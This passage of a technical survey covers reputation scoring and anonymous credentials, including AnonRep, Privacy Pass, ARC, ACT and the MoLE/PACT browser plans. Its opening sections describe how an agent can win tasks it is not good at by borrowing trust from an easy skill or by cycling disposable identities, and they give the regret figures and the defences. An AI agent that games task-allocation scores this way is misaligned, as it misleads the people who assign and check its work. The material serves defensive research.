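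Borrowing also lets an agent gain trust on an easy skill and use it on another, much as a fraudster could rate films honestly to gain influence over an investment. Suppose an attacker completes one note-taking task and has never tried a phone task. Since n is zero, the formula reduces to βmy/βm = y, so the attacker's score for phone tasks is 1. Lowering β or limiting the number of note-taking tasks doesn't help, because β and m cancel out.

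When the researchers added such an attacker to the AppWorld data, the system sent it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. Estimating from the data how closely the skills were related didn't prevent this, because honest agents who were good at taking notes were also good at phone tasks. The attack also made separate scores look useless, as their measured benefit for this pair of skills fell from 0.19 to −0.06.

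The defence that worked was to borrow nothing for an agent until the agent had at least one direct result on the skill. This reduced the attacker's gain to zero, but it also denies honest agents the benefit of borrowing when they first try a skill.

An attacker can get past this rule by attempting a phone task and failing. After one failure, the attacker needed 64 perfect note-taking results to win the phone tasks again, with a score of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failures, 64 were not enough, but the formula implies that 128 would be. This is a weak barrier if note-taking tasks are nearly free.

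An agent could get around this more easily by using disposable identities. If it succeeds at 30% of phone tasks, it could register a new identity after each failure until it passed one, which would take between three and four attempts on average. The last identity would then have one direct result and a perfect score.

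## Carrying a score between sessions without a name

An agent on a public blockchain can build up a long record, but anyone can read it. Hussain and Skillicorn (2011), in *Mitigating the linkability problem in anonymous reputation management*, point out that all the ratings given under one pseudonym form a profile. Researchers have traced supposedly anonymous film ratings to real people using little outside information. Honest users therefore have good reason to want sessions that nobody can link, but so do whitewashers, who want to escape bad scores. Cryptography can give users unlinkable sessions without letting them discard their scores.

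### AnonRep

In *AnonRep*, Zhai, Wolinsky and colleagues (2016) built a message board where each post shows its author's score but not their identity. Several servers, each run by a different organisation, jointly keep the scores. Users get a new name each round, which might last a day.

1. When Alice registers, her device picks a secret number y and computes a public key Y = g^y, where g is a number everyone knows. The servers store Y beside her score, which each of them has encrypted in turn.
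2. At the start of a round, the first server raises every key on the list to a secret power, removes its layer of encryption from every score and shuffles the list. The other servers do the same in turn. Each attaches a proof that it followed the rules.
3. The final list contains one-time names with readable scores. Alice can find her own name using y, but nobody else can tell which one is hers.
4. Alice signs a post under her one-time name, and a server attaches the score.
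5. Other users vote +1 or −1 with a *linkable ring signature*. This proves that some member of the group cast the vote without revealing which one, but exposes anyone who votes twice on the same post.
6. The servers add the votes to the score, so 4 becomes 5 after three positive votes and two negative ones. They then run the shuffle backwards, which returns the new score, encrypted again, to Y.

This example uses small numbers to show how Alice finds her name. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, with g = 2 and y = 3, so Y = 8. Two servers raise 8 to their secret powers, 2 and 5, in turn, which gives 18 and then 3. They also apply both powers to g, which gives 12, and publish the result. Alice computes 12³ = 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 3, so her name this round is 3. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can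 feasibly work out y.

Users stay anonymous if at least one server is honest, and they don't have to know which. However, if all the other servers are malicious, they can falsely accuse the honest one, and users can't tell who is lying. Users also need an anonymous network such as Tor to hide their internet addresses.

With 10,000 users, each server needed about a minute of computation per round. With 100,000, it needed about 1,000 seconds. Splitting the 100,000 users into 20 groups cut this to 50 seconds, but smaller groups give less anonymity. The paper's abstract says casting a vote among 10,000 users took under ten seconds, but the detailed measurements show only that it took under 100. The tests used 512-bit keys, which are too short to be secure today, so a secure version would be slower on the same machines.

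Anonymity weakens as users go online and offline. Suppose someone posts a recognisable series of messages over 14 rounds, and each of the other 9,999 users is online half the time. On average, fewer than one of them will have been online for all 14 rounds, so an observer who can see who is online can probably identify the author. Users could agree to post only when everyone in a fixed group is online, but then none of them could post while any member was offline.

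AnonRep also gives every vote equal weight. Weighting votes by the voters' scores would require another shuffle before voting starts.

### What a score reveals

A score can itself identify its owner. Zhai and colleagues give the example of one user with a score of 1,000 in a group where everyone else has less than 10. Suppose the group has 10,000 members, 2,000 of whom score at least 5, and the high scorer posts in two rounds, gaining three points in between:

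| What each post shows | First post | Second post | Members who could have written the second post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1,000 | 1,003 | 1 |
| Coarse band | At least 5 | At least 5 | 2,000 |

The exact scores link the two posts despite the new name, while the coarse band leaves 2,000 possible authors. A band that only one person can reach, such as "at least 900", would link the posts just as the exact scores do.

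In a more private version of AnonRep, scores stay encrypted even during the round, and users prove only that their score is at least some number b. One standard way to prove this for a hidden score r is to show that r − b can be written with a fixed number of binary digits, such as ten. The user encrypts each digit separately and proves, without revealing any of them, that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make r − b. If r is 1,000 and b is 5, the difference is 995, or 1111100011 in binary. If r were 3, the difference would be −2, which ten binary digits cannot represent.

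The high scorer loses some influence in exchange for privacy, because the site treats the post as coming from someone with a score of 5. Several coarse bands can also identify a member when combined. If members have a separate score for each skill, and a fifth of the 10,000 members reach the band shown for any one skill, three independent bands leave about 80 candidates and six leave fewer than one on average.

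### Limiting the number of signals

A simpler system gives each user a fixed supply of anonymous tokens. Privacy Pass, which dates from 2018, originally spared Tor users from solving repeated CAPTCHAs. A user who passes a check receives several tokens and later redeems them on other sites. Even if the issuer and the sites compare records, they can't match a token to the person who received it.

One version uses blind signatures, the technique behind Friedman and Resnick's one-per-person identifiers. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) summarises the arithmetic. The user multiplies a message m by rᵉ, where r is random and e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the product without being able to recover m, and the user divides that signature by r to get a valid signature on m.

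The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published the Privacy Pass protocols in June 2024. According to Mozilla (2026), Apple uses Privacy Pass to authenticate users of its Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute services, Chrome uses it to hide IP addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, extend it to ordinary websites, but only for devices that the manufacturer vouches for.

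Tokens limit how many signals a person can send, but don't measure how good those signals are. If 1,000 honest voters and 20 fake ones each use five tokens, the fakes cast 100 of the 5,100 votes. Their share stays at 2% however often they lie, and honest experts never gain extra weight. Hussain and Skillicorn's system has the same limitation, since it stops people from rating a provider more than once in a given period but doesn't check whether the ratings are accurate.

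*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (ARC) replace the many tokens with one credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes how a user can show this credential a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. The April draft of IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposed ARC for automated programs, but ruled out lists of blocked bots and audits of a bot's behaviour because both require telling bots apart.

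The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025 but abandoned it on 22 July 2026. According to the published history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group had failed to find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against a powerful quantum computer. ARC computes a tag for each use from the sum of a fixed secret number and a small counter. A quantum computer could recover that sum from the tag. If each credential allowed ten uses and two tags gave 8,000,003 and 8,000,007, they would almost certainly belong to the same user, because real secrets are far too large to fall so close together by chance. An attacker could record the tags now and link them years later.

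### Penalties that users have to carry

A credential that records behaviour has to include bad behaviour as well as good. *Signatures of Reputation*, by Bethencourt, Shi and Song, describes a scheme in which users collect votes and prove their reputation anonymously, but the score can only go up. If users kept negative votes themselves, they could leave them out.

Anonymous blocking systems prevent this in two main ways. In one, the site keeps a list of sessions in which someone misbehaved, and each visitor proves that none of those sessions was theirs. The proof takes longer as the list grows. In the other, the visitor's credential stores the penalty.

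*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (ACT), which Schlesinger and Katz (2026) specified in a draft standard, make the second approach possible. Each credential contains a hidden number and works only once. To use it, the visitor reveals its serial number, proves that the hidden number is high enough and requests a replacement. The site can raise or lower the number in the replacement without learning what it is. Suppose a site requires a score of at least 5:

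| Visit | Hidden score | Test | Behaviour | Change | Score in the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Pass | Useful comment | +2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | Pass | Spam | −9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Fail | – | – | – |

The spammer may still have a copy of the credential worth 12, but the site has recorded its serial number as spent. The site can block a visitor completely by refusing to issue a replacement. Patton explains that a quantum computer couldn't link the uses of an ACT credential, because what the issuer sees is consistent with every possible serial number.

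In ACT, the site normally returns the replacement credential during the same visit, so it must judge the visitor's behaviour immediately. If other users report the spam a day later, the site can't tell which credential's score to reduce unless it has held back the replacement. This makes ACT a poor fit for methods such as the Influence Limiter, which score a rating once the outcome is known. AnonRep updates scores at the end of each round, so its users have more time to react.

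A single test also supports only two weights, full or none. Finer weights need more thresholds, which reveal more about the score. The cryptography only preserves the score, so the site still needs another way to decide what counts as good behaviour, such as comparing ratings with known answers.

### Plans for web browsers

Browser makers want to use credentials like these across the web. At a workshop in London in May 2026, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team, Mozilla and others sketched a system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, set out the underlying design:

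- An *Anchor*, such as a shop where the user has an account, gives the user a few single-use endorsements.
- A *Moderator*, which controls access to one or more sites, exchanges an endorsement for a credential. It learns that the endorsement came from an Anchor it trusts, but not which one.
- The Moderator then adjusts the credential according to the user's behaviour.

The design also covers AI agents. Cloudflare noted in October 2025 that blocking an entire agent platform because of one abusive user also blocks honest people who want to order pizza. Under MoLE, an agent can present its user's credential, and the user bears any penalty the agent incurs.

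In June, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing PACT. It was still not live on 31 July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). The MoLE documents are individual proposals, not standards, and leave several parts unfinished. The July version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* has already switched from ARC to MoLE with ACT credentials.

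### Rationing, lending and wrong penalties

Someone still has to limit how many credentials each person gets. An abuser who holds E endorsements and can make X requests before losing a credential can make X × E requests in total. At 20 requests per credential, three endorsements allow 60 requests and 1,000 endorsements allow 20,000. Mozilla suggests tying endorsements to things that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as phone numbers or paid subscriptions. But an attacker on Community Notes can keep a phone number for about $3 a month. Anyone who stole an Anchor's signing key could create unlimited endorsements.

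Because the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a user, all new credentials must start with the same access. Mozilla says that level will in practice have to suit the weakest Anchor, so a paying subscriber starts no higher than someone who solved a CAPTCHA. Mozilla also suggests CAPTCHAs for visitors without endorsements, although bots can now solve them. If solving one earns a new credential, a blocked bot can start again.

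People can also lend or sell their credentials. A seller and a buyer can't both use the same one, because the first use cancels the other copy. But a Moderator can't tell from the credential who is presenting it, which also lets an agent act for its user. A lender risks their own score, but someone about to leave loses nothing by selling. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) lists tying tokens to a device as an open problem for a simpler version based on Privacy Pass.

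A wrong penalty also stays on an honest user's credential. They can't clear it by deleting a cookie, and it affects their access to every site that uses the same Moderator. As with flags on Wikipedia edits, even a low error rate eventually affects most regular users. The site can't look up the visit that caused the penalty, and a user who identifies it to appeal gives up their anonymity for that visit.

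AnonRep lets users ask a randomly chosen server to replay the calculation of their score. This can correct a miscounted vote, but not an unfair one. In MoLE, a user can start again with a new endorsement. If Anchors issue one endorsement per user each month, both honest users and spammers wait at most a month for a clean credential.
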